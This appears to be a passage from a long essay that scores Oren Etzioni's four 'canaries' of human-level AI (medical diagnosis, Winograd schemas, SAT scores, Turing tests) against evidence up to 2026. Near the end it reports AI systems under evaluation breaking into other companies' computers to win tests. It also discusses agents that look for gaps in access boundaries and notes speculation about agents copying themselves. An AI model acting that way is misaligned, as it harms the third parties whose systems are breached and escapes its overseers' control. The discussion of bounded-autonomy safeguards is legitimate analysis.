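In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which AI had a much larger lead, and announced it in a post titled *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several agents that act as a panel of doctors, asking for information, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. The system diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

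The 36 percent figure understates what the medical profession can do. In practice, specialists or teams from several departments handle such cases, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the comparison left specialists out. The emergency cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, so they bear more directly on Etzioni's condition. MAI-DxO still led by 33 percentage points on those cases.

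The simulation also leaves out real patients, who may forget symptoms, get frightened or refuse tests. With no patients to recover or get worse, the study measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether anyone would have been better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) emphasizes. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that also worked on the AMIE study, but it gave no start date.

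Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had published a related result in *Science* in April, after testing a reasoning model from OpenAI on cases that included the records of real emergency patients. In one case, the model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained what was wrong. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). DHInsights (2026) quotes Brodeur, who also co-authored this study: "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians".

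The evidence on consulting other doctors is much thinner. MAI-DxO's panel consists of AI agents, so in effect the system consults itself. In an earlier simulation that Brodeur and colleagues cite, AMIE took the patient's history and passed its findings and a plan to a supervising doctor, and it did this better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors. But a doctor may also have to ask a surgeon whether an operation is worth the risk and then weigh an answer that seems wrong, which none of these studies tested.

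### When the patient leads the conversation

AMIE's designers built it to run an interview, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health have to run the conversation themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works by giving 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

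| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Fewer than 34.5 percent of the participants' own final answers included a relevant condition. The right answer got lost both when participants described the symptoms and when the models explained what might be wrong. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out relevant information in 16 of them, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants could not reliably tell which. The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming conditions, and about as well at choosing what to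 do.

The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Etzioni's condition includes interviewing the patient, and a doctor who misses a diagnosis because the patient never mentioned a stiff neck is partly at fault for not asking. The result therefore counts against these three models, even though they had the medical knowledge. It counts less against AMIE, which keeps a running list of the information it is still missing. The three models were already old when the trial was published, and healthy people acting out a written scenario may take less care than sick people.

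Researchers disagree about how much such failures reveal. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes them to the models as well as to the patients' descriptions, because training on text teaches a model to continue the text it is given, not to notice missing information. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the measured failure to how researchers set up the tests. A check by Bean and colleagues supports some caution about test formats. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, scores rose and were only weakly related to the results with people. Human actors played the patients in AMIE's tests, but they were trained to present a case well.

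### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first tried fixed decision trees, but these did not cover the variety of situations its staff faced. Penda then adopted AI Consult, a system built on a language model. AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. In a study of about 40,000 visits, it led to fuller notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

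*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

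Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4 percent. The trial therefore does not show that the advice was poor. The officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of the cases, and the experts thought the officers' decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 percent. As in Bean and colleagues' trial, much of the medical information in the model never reached the patient. This matters to anyone buying such a system, but Etzioni asked what an AI could do as the doctor rather than how well people take its advice.

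### Prescribing in Utah

In Utah, AI has begun to do a small part of a doctor's job under its own authority. The state already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which Nolla calls a first for the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

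Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already prescribing for some patients. The state's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), waives certain rules for twelve months from launch. It states that the waiver is not an endorsement, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under the laws that remain in force.

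### Ability, permission and touch

An AI that picks an acne cream from a short list needs much less ability than AMIE has shown, yet it prescribes for real patients and AMIE does not. Whether an AI is allowed to prescribe depends on how much harm a mistake could do, who would be liable for it and how easily a physician could catch it. A state could license a simple program for a safe task, or keep an excellent one out of every hospital. So Utah's pilots are only weak evidence that the third canary has been triggered, and the lack of a licensed AI doctor elsewhere is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

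*New article from Oren Etzioni* instead takes the canary to mean AI doctors in practical use, and by that standard it is plainly not met. Etzioni's wording does not support this reading, since he asked for a system that approximates doctors' abilities. The article adds that developers would have had to solve limited versions of the AI safety problem before AI doctors were in use, though whether those solutions would carry over to human-level AI is a separate debate.

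However, the two are hard to separate completely. "Unanticipated circumstances" arise mainly in practice, and as long as a physician watches every chat or approves every plan, researchers learn little about how a system would handle them alone. Rules that protect patients by requiring this oversight also delay the evidence needed to judge whether the sign has appeared.

Physical examination is a different kind of limit, because a language model cannot feel for a lump or listen to a chest without instruments and someone to hold them. Etzioni did not name this task, and human-level AI concerns intellectual work, so the canary should depend on whether the AI knows what to examine and what the findings mean, not on whether it can perform the examination itself. The video version of AMIE did well on the part of this that can be done over a screen.

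### How much of the condition is met

The third canary is partly met. AI systems interview selected patients competently and diagnose at least as well as primary care doctors. In tests with actors, they also manage illness over several visits. Nobody has shown that a system can consult colleagues as a doctor does, or handle pregnancy, psychiatric crises, emergencies and whatever other problems patients bring without a physician standing by. Etzioni's wording includes unanticipated circumstances, which scripted cases don't test because everything in them is planned in advance. If success with actors and case files were enough, the condition would be close to met.

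The verdict may also be out of date. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 in the Boston study and Penda's trial used GPT-4o, both well behind the best models of December 2026.

This canary is a more informative sign of human-level AI than the self-driving car, because several of the medical systems run on general models. Waymo's engineers built a machine for one task. The first AMIE was specially trained on simulated medical conversations, but the one in Boston was an ordinary Gemini model with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning. Penda's system was also a general model with instructions, and IT之家 reports that most of MAI-DxO's improvement came from the general models underneath it. Etzioni complained in 2020 that people had to build each "idiot savant" separately, but that complaint applies much less to these systems, since the same kind of model that diagnoses lupus also writes software.

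Medicine is one of the best-documented professions, so a model trained on most of its textbooks and case reports may still do better at diagnosis than its abilities elsewhere would suggest. That would explain why the results are strongest when the case is already written down and weakest when someone first has to interview the patient.

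## Fourth sign: conversation and common sense

Etzioni rejected the full Turing test as a canary but accepted limited versions of it, including a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic" with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He thought a few minutes of conversation would show how little Alexa or Google Home understood. He wrote that such systems could not grasp people's motivations or answer basic physical questions, such as whether a jumbo jet would fit through a window.

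As a demonstration, Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He reasoned that a program that can't compare the sizes of objects can't tell whether "it" means the trophy or the bag, and that such a program was not about to take over the world.

Alexa's answer does not support such a specific diagnosis, because it would probably have failed in the same way if Etzioni had said "the trophy" instead of "it". In 2020, Alexa mostly matched requests to a fixed set of functions, such as playing music or setting a timer, and packing advice was not among them. Etzioni was also testing a household gadget, although researchers at his own institute already had a program that got about nine in ten sentences of this kind right.

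### How a Winograd schema works

The trophy sentence comes from a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. Its history is the subject of a retrospective by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to:

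- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

Grammatically, "it" could refer to either object in both sentences. A reader can tell which one is meant by knowing that one thing doesn't fit inside another if the first is too large or the second is too small. So "it" must refer to the trophy in the sentence with "large" and the suitcase in the sentence with "small".

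Because the sentences come in pairs, any rule that ignores the changed word gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would choose the suitcase both times and be right once. Examiners use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a rule scores 50 percent on average, the same as guessing.

Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve through word associations. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can work out what "it" refers to just from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together. Sentences that avoid these clues and still sound natural are hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who wrote most of the early collection, produced about three pairs an hour, and the standard set has only 273 questions.

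### From guessing to 90 percent

The only formal contest took place in 2016, with a $25,000 prize. Kocijan and colleagues report that it tested six programs on 60 pronoun problems from published texts, as a qualifying round for the real schemas. The best program got 58 percent. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* gives the researchers' pass mark as 90 percent. In the same article, Leora Morgenstern, who helped run the challenge, explains that voice assistants must be able to follow pronouns to keep up a dialogue, because people constantly refer back to things they said earlier.

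Scores then rose quickly. The table's figures were collected in *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), except for GPT-3's score, which comes from *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). BERT is a language model developed by Google, and RoBERTa is one developed by Facebook.

| Year | Program | Score on Winograd schemas |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.8% |
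| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on similar questions | 72.2% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | nearly 90% |
| | People | 92.1% to 96.5% |

A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* suggested that Etzioni might not have heard about GPT-2's improvement from about 63 to 71 percent. Etzioni very likely knew of a much larger improvement, the 90.1 percent reported by Sakaguchi and colleagues at his institute, AI2. They reported it in November 2019, three months before his article appeared, and thanked him for his feedback.

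However, they did not believe that the 90 percent meant what it seemed to mean. Their aim was to find out whether programs had acquired common sense or were exploiting patterns that the question writers had left in by accident. Some of the original questions did contain such patterns. If a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, the answer is the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. An earlier study had found 37 questions of this sort among the 273. They cannot explain the whole score, though. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average

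$$\frac{37+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 236}{273}\approx 57\%.$$

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected subtler patterns as well, so they built a larger and harder test, WinoGrande. They paid people online to write 77,000 questions, had others check them, and kept the 53,000 that passed. Then they filtered out questions that a program could answer from surface patterns:

1. They used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers.
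2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. Each then guessed the answers to questions it had not seen.
3. They scored each question by the share of guesses that were right, and removed up to 500 questions that the classifiers had got right at least 75 percent of the time.
4. They repeated the process until there were too few easy questions left to remove.

In one question that the filter caught, a monkey loved playing with some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can pick the balls by matching the positive words "loved" and "exciting", so the correct answer doesn't require any knowledge of monkeys or toys.

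On the 12,282 questions that remained, people scored 94.0 percent and the best program 79.1 percent. Yejin Choi, who led the research, concluded that a high score on the original test was "just a data-set-specific achievement" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). But the filter partly guaranteed the program's lower score, because it used RoBERTa to choose which questions to remove, and RoBERTa was also the program tested. The amount of practice the program needed is better evidence of a real gap. It scored 59 percent after about 800 practice questions and needed about 41,000 to reach 79 percent. By extrapolation, it would have needed more than 118,000 to match people, who need no practice.

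In the same paper, however, practice on WinoGrande also raised RoBERTa's score from 86.4 to 90.6 percent on a different test, in which a program has to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event. Pronoun tricks alone would not have helped there. GPT-3 then got its score of nearly 90 percent on the original schemas without special training for them. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). The objection that programs had merely practiced for the test was much weaker by then, although the original questions had been on the web for years and could have been in the models' training text.

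### Why the test's creators were not persuaded

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, co-wrote the retrospective with Kocijan and colleagues. They concluded that programs had largely overcome the test without acquiring reliable common sense. The schemas were easy for people to solve and easy to grade, but they turned out to be an inadequate test of common sense.

The designers trace the mistake to their assumption that a machine would have to resolve these pronouns as people seem to, by using what they know about suitcases, gratitude or city councils. But a model trained on half a trillion words can learn enough about how sentences usually go to choose the right noun, and may still be unable to apply what people know about suitcases when it plans how to load a container. The questions also covered little of everyday life. Almost none dealt with what one person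 believes about another's beliefs, for example.

This could look like moving the goalposts, since the designers had expected much more from a machine that passed, but several researchers had warned them early on. In February 2011, years before any program did well, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. In 2013, the researcher Charles Ortiz suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to grade explanations and decided against it. Later models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it, so the requirement would have made the test harder to pass.

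Kocijan and colleagues also said they would be more impressed by a system that could read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Agents now routinely do the second. The agents that retrained misbehaving models, for example, started from a written description of a failure and worked on it for up to two days. Such work has no question set, so success at it is harder to attribute to patterns in the questions.

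### From fourth-grade science to the SAT

Etzioni's other marker of common sense was the school exam. He wrote in 2014 that software could not pass a fourth-grade science test, which he thought was harder than it looked. On the podcast *Voices in AI* in 2017, he called such questions a much harder problem for AI than Go. A pupil who knows what photosynthesis is still has to apply it when a question asks what happens to a plant moved nearer to the window.

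His institute's program Aristo, which scored 91.6 percent on eighth-grade questions in 2019, got many questions of this kind right. One asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. Answering that they move more rapidly requires knowing that melting involves heat and that heat speeds up particles. Clark and colleagues checked whether Aristo was exploiting clues in the answer choices by training a version that saw only those choices. That version got 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so most of Aristo's score depended on the questions. Aristo also averaged 93.3 percent on three eighth-grade exams written after the project began.

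But Aristo depended heavily on looking things up. Clark and colleagues studied 30 of its mistakes and found that in 17 it had not retrieved any sentence supporting the right answer. It had good evidence but chose wrongly in only four. In one of those, it chose astronomical units instead of light-years for the distance between solar systems, a mistake a person could easily make.

In October 2020, a few months after GPT-3's release, Etzioni raised the standard. He told Stanford HAI that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, and that nobody should rely on it to take the SAT, the American college admissions test. Asked about the Turing test, he said he would first give a program the full SAT, including the essay questions, and talk about movies and the weather only if it did well.

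Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 out of 800 in math, around the 90th percentile in each. By then, the College Board had dropped the SAT essay for most students. On comparable tests, GPT-4's essays were mediocre. It scored 4 out of 6 in writing on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, and 2 out of 5 on Advanced Placement English Language, a college-level exam for high school students.

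The SAT was only the first stage of Etzioni's Turing test, and GPT-4 did well on the part of the SAT that still existed. Its scores in 2023 also met his 2017 canary, that AI programs should be "doing well on standardized tests". Aristo had partly met it in 2019.

### The test that was supposed to mark the arrival

Etzioni treated passing the full Turing test as a sign that human-level AI had already arrived. Turing's version starts with a parlor game in which a man and a woman, both hidden, each try to convince an interrogator that they are the woman. Turing replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test, though many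 people quote it as the pass mark.

A program can do well at this game by dodging questions. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4", according to Scientific American. Etzioni agreed with the journalist John Markoff that the test, as people usually ran it, measured human gullibility.

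The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the most careful experiment so far, described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a language model at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results, along with those of a later run with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations.

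| Program | Time | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
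| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A judge who cannot tell the two apart would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the actual people did. LLaMa-3.1 did equally well when the time was tripled. ELIZA did a little worse with the extra time, as one would expect if more questions expose a shallow program.

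Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says these are not the kinds of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Models without a persona scored low. They were told they were in a Turing test but not how to behave, and they often failed to work out what would give them away. This is a weakness in understanding other people, the first item on Etzioni's list of what AI lacked.

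The arrival sign is partly met under the wording of Etzioni's article, which says the test is passed when a person can't tell a machine from a human. Models have done this in conversations of up to 15 minutes, with a persona that people wrote for them and judges who had no special training. But Etzioni told Stanford HAI that he meant a "careful and methodical and comprehensive" examination, and none of these experiments included one.

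The result also counts against the test as a sign that human-level AI has arrived. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, passed both versions but was nowhere near matching people across nearly the whole range of intellectual tasks. Etzioni had expected the canaries to come before a machine passed the test, but machines passed a short version before any self-driving car or AI doctor had fully met his conditions.

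### A two-hour interview

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Large language models pass the Turing test*, wanted to see AI pass under other conditions before anyone called the test passed. The conditions are much stricter in a well-known bet from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wagered $10,000 against the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029.

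Under their rules, three judges each interview four candidates by text, three people and one machine, spending two hours with each. That is eight times as long as in Jones and Bergen's longer experiment. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank for seeming human must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

With only three judges, luck matters. If a machine has a probability $p$ of fooling each judge, independently of the others, it fools at least two of them with probability

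$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

A machine with $p=0.3$ would usually fail to convince a judge, but it would still meet the first requirement about 22 percent of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely.

Two hours would be enough time for the kind of exam questions and essay Etzioni described. But by 2026 such questions might expose a machine mainly because its answers were too good. He had said that a program should also "make the same mistakes that humans make", and a system with more knowledge than any of the human candidates has to hide it throughout the interview. A win for Kapor may therefore be a poor measure of how intelligent machines were in 2029.

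### Talking out loud

A year before Etzioni's article, Knight (2019) reported in *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* that the MIT researcher Boris Katz thought the AI techniques of the time would never make Siri or Alexa truly smart. Katz's own work had helped make voice assistants possible. Those assistants did need replacing, and in February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa built on large language models.

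In early 2026, machines were still easier to recognize in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that listen and talk, human judges recognized about 84 percent of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but correctly classified only 70 percent of those between two humans. Nine AI models also judged the recordings, and all of them did worse than the human judges. One, Baichuan-Audio, recognized only 15 percent of the dialogues that involved a machine.

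This does not count against the fourth canary, because Etzioni did not require Alexa to pass as human. A person can have a substantive conversation about the causes of the First World War with an obviously synthetic voice.

### Why this canary is met

Etzioni did not say how good the dialogue had to be. A fair reading is that an AI system should be able to discuss a complicated subject with an ordinary person for some time, follow what the person means, including what their pronouns refer to, and give relevant, informed responses. AMIE did this with its 100 patients in Boston, and its video version did it aloud with actors instead of patients.

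The fourth canary is therefore met. Etzioni wrote about "an AI like Alexa or Google Home", so Alexa was an example and did not itself have to meet the condition. The new Alexa also runs on the same kind of model as the systems that do meet it.

Etzioni asked for a substantive dialogue but didn't require it to be consistently excellent. A stricter reading, requiring conversation as reliable as a thoughtful person's, might change the verdict. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial fell well short of that standard, often failing to ask about the symptom that mattered, but those models were old.

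It is less clear that the sign fulfilled its purpose. Etzioni expected conversation to require an understanding of people and the physical world, just as Levesque's colleagues expected pronouns to require common sense. Language models learned to handle both from enormous amounts of text, and the history of the schemas shows that a machine can talk sensibly about trophies and suitcases before it can reliably pack a suitcase. But tricks are much less likely to work in an open conversation than on a narrow puzzle like the schemas, because a person can change the subject at any moment.

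The fourth canary also adds little evidence beyond the third, since both come from the same advance in language models and conversation is a large part of interviewing a patient.

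## What Etzioni said later, and whether there was ample time to prepare

Etzioni is known to have scored his own list only once, in October 2020, eight months after the article appeared. He told Stanford HAI that the canaries "haven't yet fallen", though he warned against complete complacency. If one fell, he said, AI would turn out to be much closer than people had thought. As long as none did, the danger would stay hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out". His known later statements show how his view of AI developed, but they don't include a verdict on any of the four canaries.

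### Why GPT-3 did not change his mind

OpenAI had released GPT-3 a few months before the interview, and Etzioni spent much of the interview explaining why the model did not impress him. His first argument was that GPT-3 was "déjà vu all over again". In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and people concluded that human-level intelligence was near. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, later caused similar excitement, as did a method called explanation-based learning when Etzioni was an undergraduate.

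A history of false alarms is a good reason to start out skeptical. But no one can use it to predict which new method will be the exception, because a method that eventually worked would have met with the same excitement and skepticism.

His second argument was that GPT-3 only computes how likely each word is to come next, and that doing this over a huge amount of text does not amount to reading or understanding it. This argument looks weak in hindsight. Predicting the next word is a simple training goal, but doing it well can take complicated abilities. For example, a model predicts the next line of a physics solution better if it can do the physics. GPT-4, which OpenAI also trained to predict text, later did well on the SAT.

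Etzioni was more careful about the long run. A child can start using a word after hearing it once, while GPT-3 had needed hundreds of times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime, so the two learn in different ways. He asked, but did not answer, whether GPT-3's way might still be another route to intelligence, since a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird.

### From narrow programs to general tools

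In June 2021 Etzioni was the guest on *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI* (2021), an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast. The words "worrying about" in the title fit his position since 2016, that people could reasonably think about the danger over the long term but should not worry about it now. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, he discussed existential risk again on the podcast Computing Up (2023), along with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

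In his 2020 article, Etzioni wrote that people construct each AI system "manually and separately", and he contrasted such systems with the versatility of a five-year-old. In December 2023, he described a change on the podcast of GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. AI "used to be narrow", he said, and moving to a new application had meant starting from scratch. The biggest surprise, he said, was "the emergence of general tools". He and his colleagues had long known about AI's potential, but he did not think any of them had anticipated how quickly and dramatically it would arrive.

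This removes one of the reasons he gave for thinking that human-level AI was decades away. It does not refute the claim, since a system can be general and still do most things worse than a person. It also exposes a gap in the list, because none of the four canaries is a single system that handles many unrelated tasks, even though Etzioni criticized AlphaZero in the article for failing to broaden its scope. He had defined a canary as a program developing a fundamental new capability, and generality is a strong candidate. Someone watching only for the four named signs would have had no prompt to look for it. By his own account, the most important development of those years surprised him, even though the point of naming signs in advance is to avoid surprise.

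Etzioni did not wait for a canary before acting on forged media. In 2020 he told Stanford HAI that fake audio and video put "the fabric of reality" under siege. He later founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built tools for detecting deepfakes, and ran it for more than a year before the 2024 elections. Early in 2026 he said that deepfakes had not significantly changed the results. Criminals were already using forged voices in 2020, whereas nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence. Still, he prepared for the harm to elections before he knew how serious it would be, as his critics wanted people to do for human-level AI.

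### Tools that act

By early 2026, Etzioni's main complaint about AI was that it was erratic. At an event near Seattle that GeekWire covered, he said that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and then produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He also disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had claimed that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. Etzioni called AI systems "power tools, but still tools".

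The complaint fits the British trial of medical chatbots, in which chatbots gave opposite advice in response to very similar descriptions of a brain hemorrhage. Etzioni's 2020 article did not make reliability a separate condition, so the complaint does not change the verdicts on the canaries, but it affects how much meeting a canary proves.

Calling AI a tool is less reassuring than it was when Etzioni answered Bostrom in 2014, because companies now build systems that act on their own. At the 2026 event, he said that closing the gap between AI that talks and AI that acts defined the moment. Vercept, a company he co-founded, builds agents that look at a user's screen, find the buttons and carry out tasks. A person still gives such an agent its task, which is presumably what he means by a tool, but the agent may not carry it out in a way the person would accept.

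Etzioni took up that problem in an August 2026 column for GeekWire. Between July 21 and August 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that AI systems under evaluation had broken into other companies' computers. He wrote that nobody should have been surprised. His Murphy's Law of AI is that anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong, because it pursues a goal whether or not people like the implications. The systems' goal was to win a test, and breaking in was the shortest path to a high score. He added that this requires only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard", not superintelligence.

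This is close to Bostrom's 2012 argument, in which a system without malice does harm because harmful steps help it reach its goal. Etzioni even thinks agents that open accounts and buy computing power are a short step from spawning copies of themselves. He differs from many safety researchers over the remedy. He thinks that perfect alignment is unachievable and that nobody can say what AI should be aligned to. He proposes "bounded autonomy", which means limiting what an agent can access instead of its goals. People set the limits in advance, and software outside the model enforces them.

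To show why alignment is not enough, he imagines a model that behaves properly 99.9 percent of the time. Over millions of tasks a day, it would still commit thousands of violations. With $N$ tasks a day, a share $v$ in which the model tries to break a rule, and a share $b$ of those attempts that get past the boundary, the number of successful violations is

$$N \times v \times b.$$

For 5 million tasks and $v=0.001$, the model makes 5,000 attempts a day. If the boundary stops all but one in a thousand, 5 succeed. But if developers give up on alignment and the model makes an attempt in 10 percent of its tasks, 500 get through the same boundary. This is a reason to use boundaries together with alignment rather than in place of it. The calculation also holds $b$ fixed, but a model that looks for gaps in a boundary will raise $b$.

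He also objects that alignment does nothing about people who remove a model's safety training. That is true, but people who do this on purpose are unlikely to put a boundary around the resulting model.

Etzioni kept his older priorities. Later that month, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), he agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net. In 2020 he had said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from problems such as employment. He can fairly say that he was right about jobs, but this does not show that it was a mistake to worry about superintelligence.

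### The debate with Max Tegmark

In October 2026 Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* he had dismissed as speculation in the 2020 article. Both had sounded optimistic in an earlier joint interview with the Seattle public radio station KUOW, where Etzioni said that people should not be as afraid as they were and Tegmark wanted more attention to the benefits of AI. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* that in the debate they disagreed about whether OpenAI's incident that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error.

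The break-in could have been both a human mistake and a case of models going "rogue". People made a mistake in building the test environment if a better one would have prevented the break-in. "Rogue" is also a fair description if the models found a route that nobody had suggested or wanted, although the word wrongly implies rebellion. Etzioni's August column describes both a poor boundary and a system that exploited it.

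If the incident was simply human error, fixing the error solves the problem. But a boundary that holds against one model may fail against a more capable one, and engineers will then have to find their own mistakes faster than the models do.

The two men agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, a long-standing rule in computer security, and that corporate self-regulation will not work. In 2020 Etzioni had written that "we" would have ample time to prepare, without saying who "we" were. By October 2026 he did not think companies could prepare on their own.

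### When the lead time began

Etzioni assumed that after a canary collapsed, there would be ample time before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and identify red lines. The table gives approximate dates for the evidence on each canary.

| Sign | When strong evidence appeared | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that sets up its own learning problems | 2025, when The AI Scientist wrote its own loss function, and 2026, when agents retrained other models | Partly met |
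| Cars that drive as well as people | 2024, by the end of which Waymo had driven 50 million driverless miles with far fewer crashes than people | Partly met |
| AI doctors | 2025, when AMIE did better than doctors in a trial with actors and interviewed its first real patients | Partly met |
| Substantive conversation | 2023 with GPT-4, or 2025 with AMIE's patient interviews | Met |

Under Etzioni's wording, the lead time begins when the first canary collapses, so it is counted from the collapse of the fourth canary. March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, is a reasonable date for that. Counted from then, the lead time had reached three years and nine months by December 2026, and human-level AI had not yet arrived. An assessor who considers GPT-4 too unreliable and counts from AMIE's interviews instead would get less than two years.

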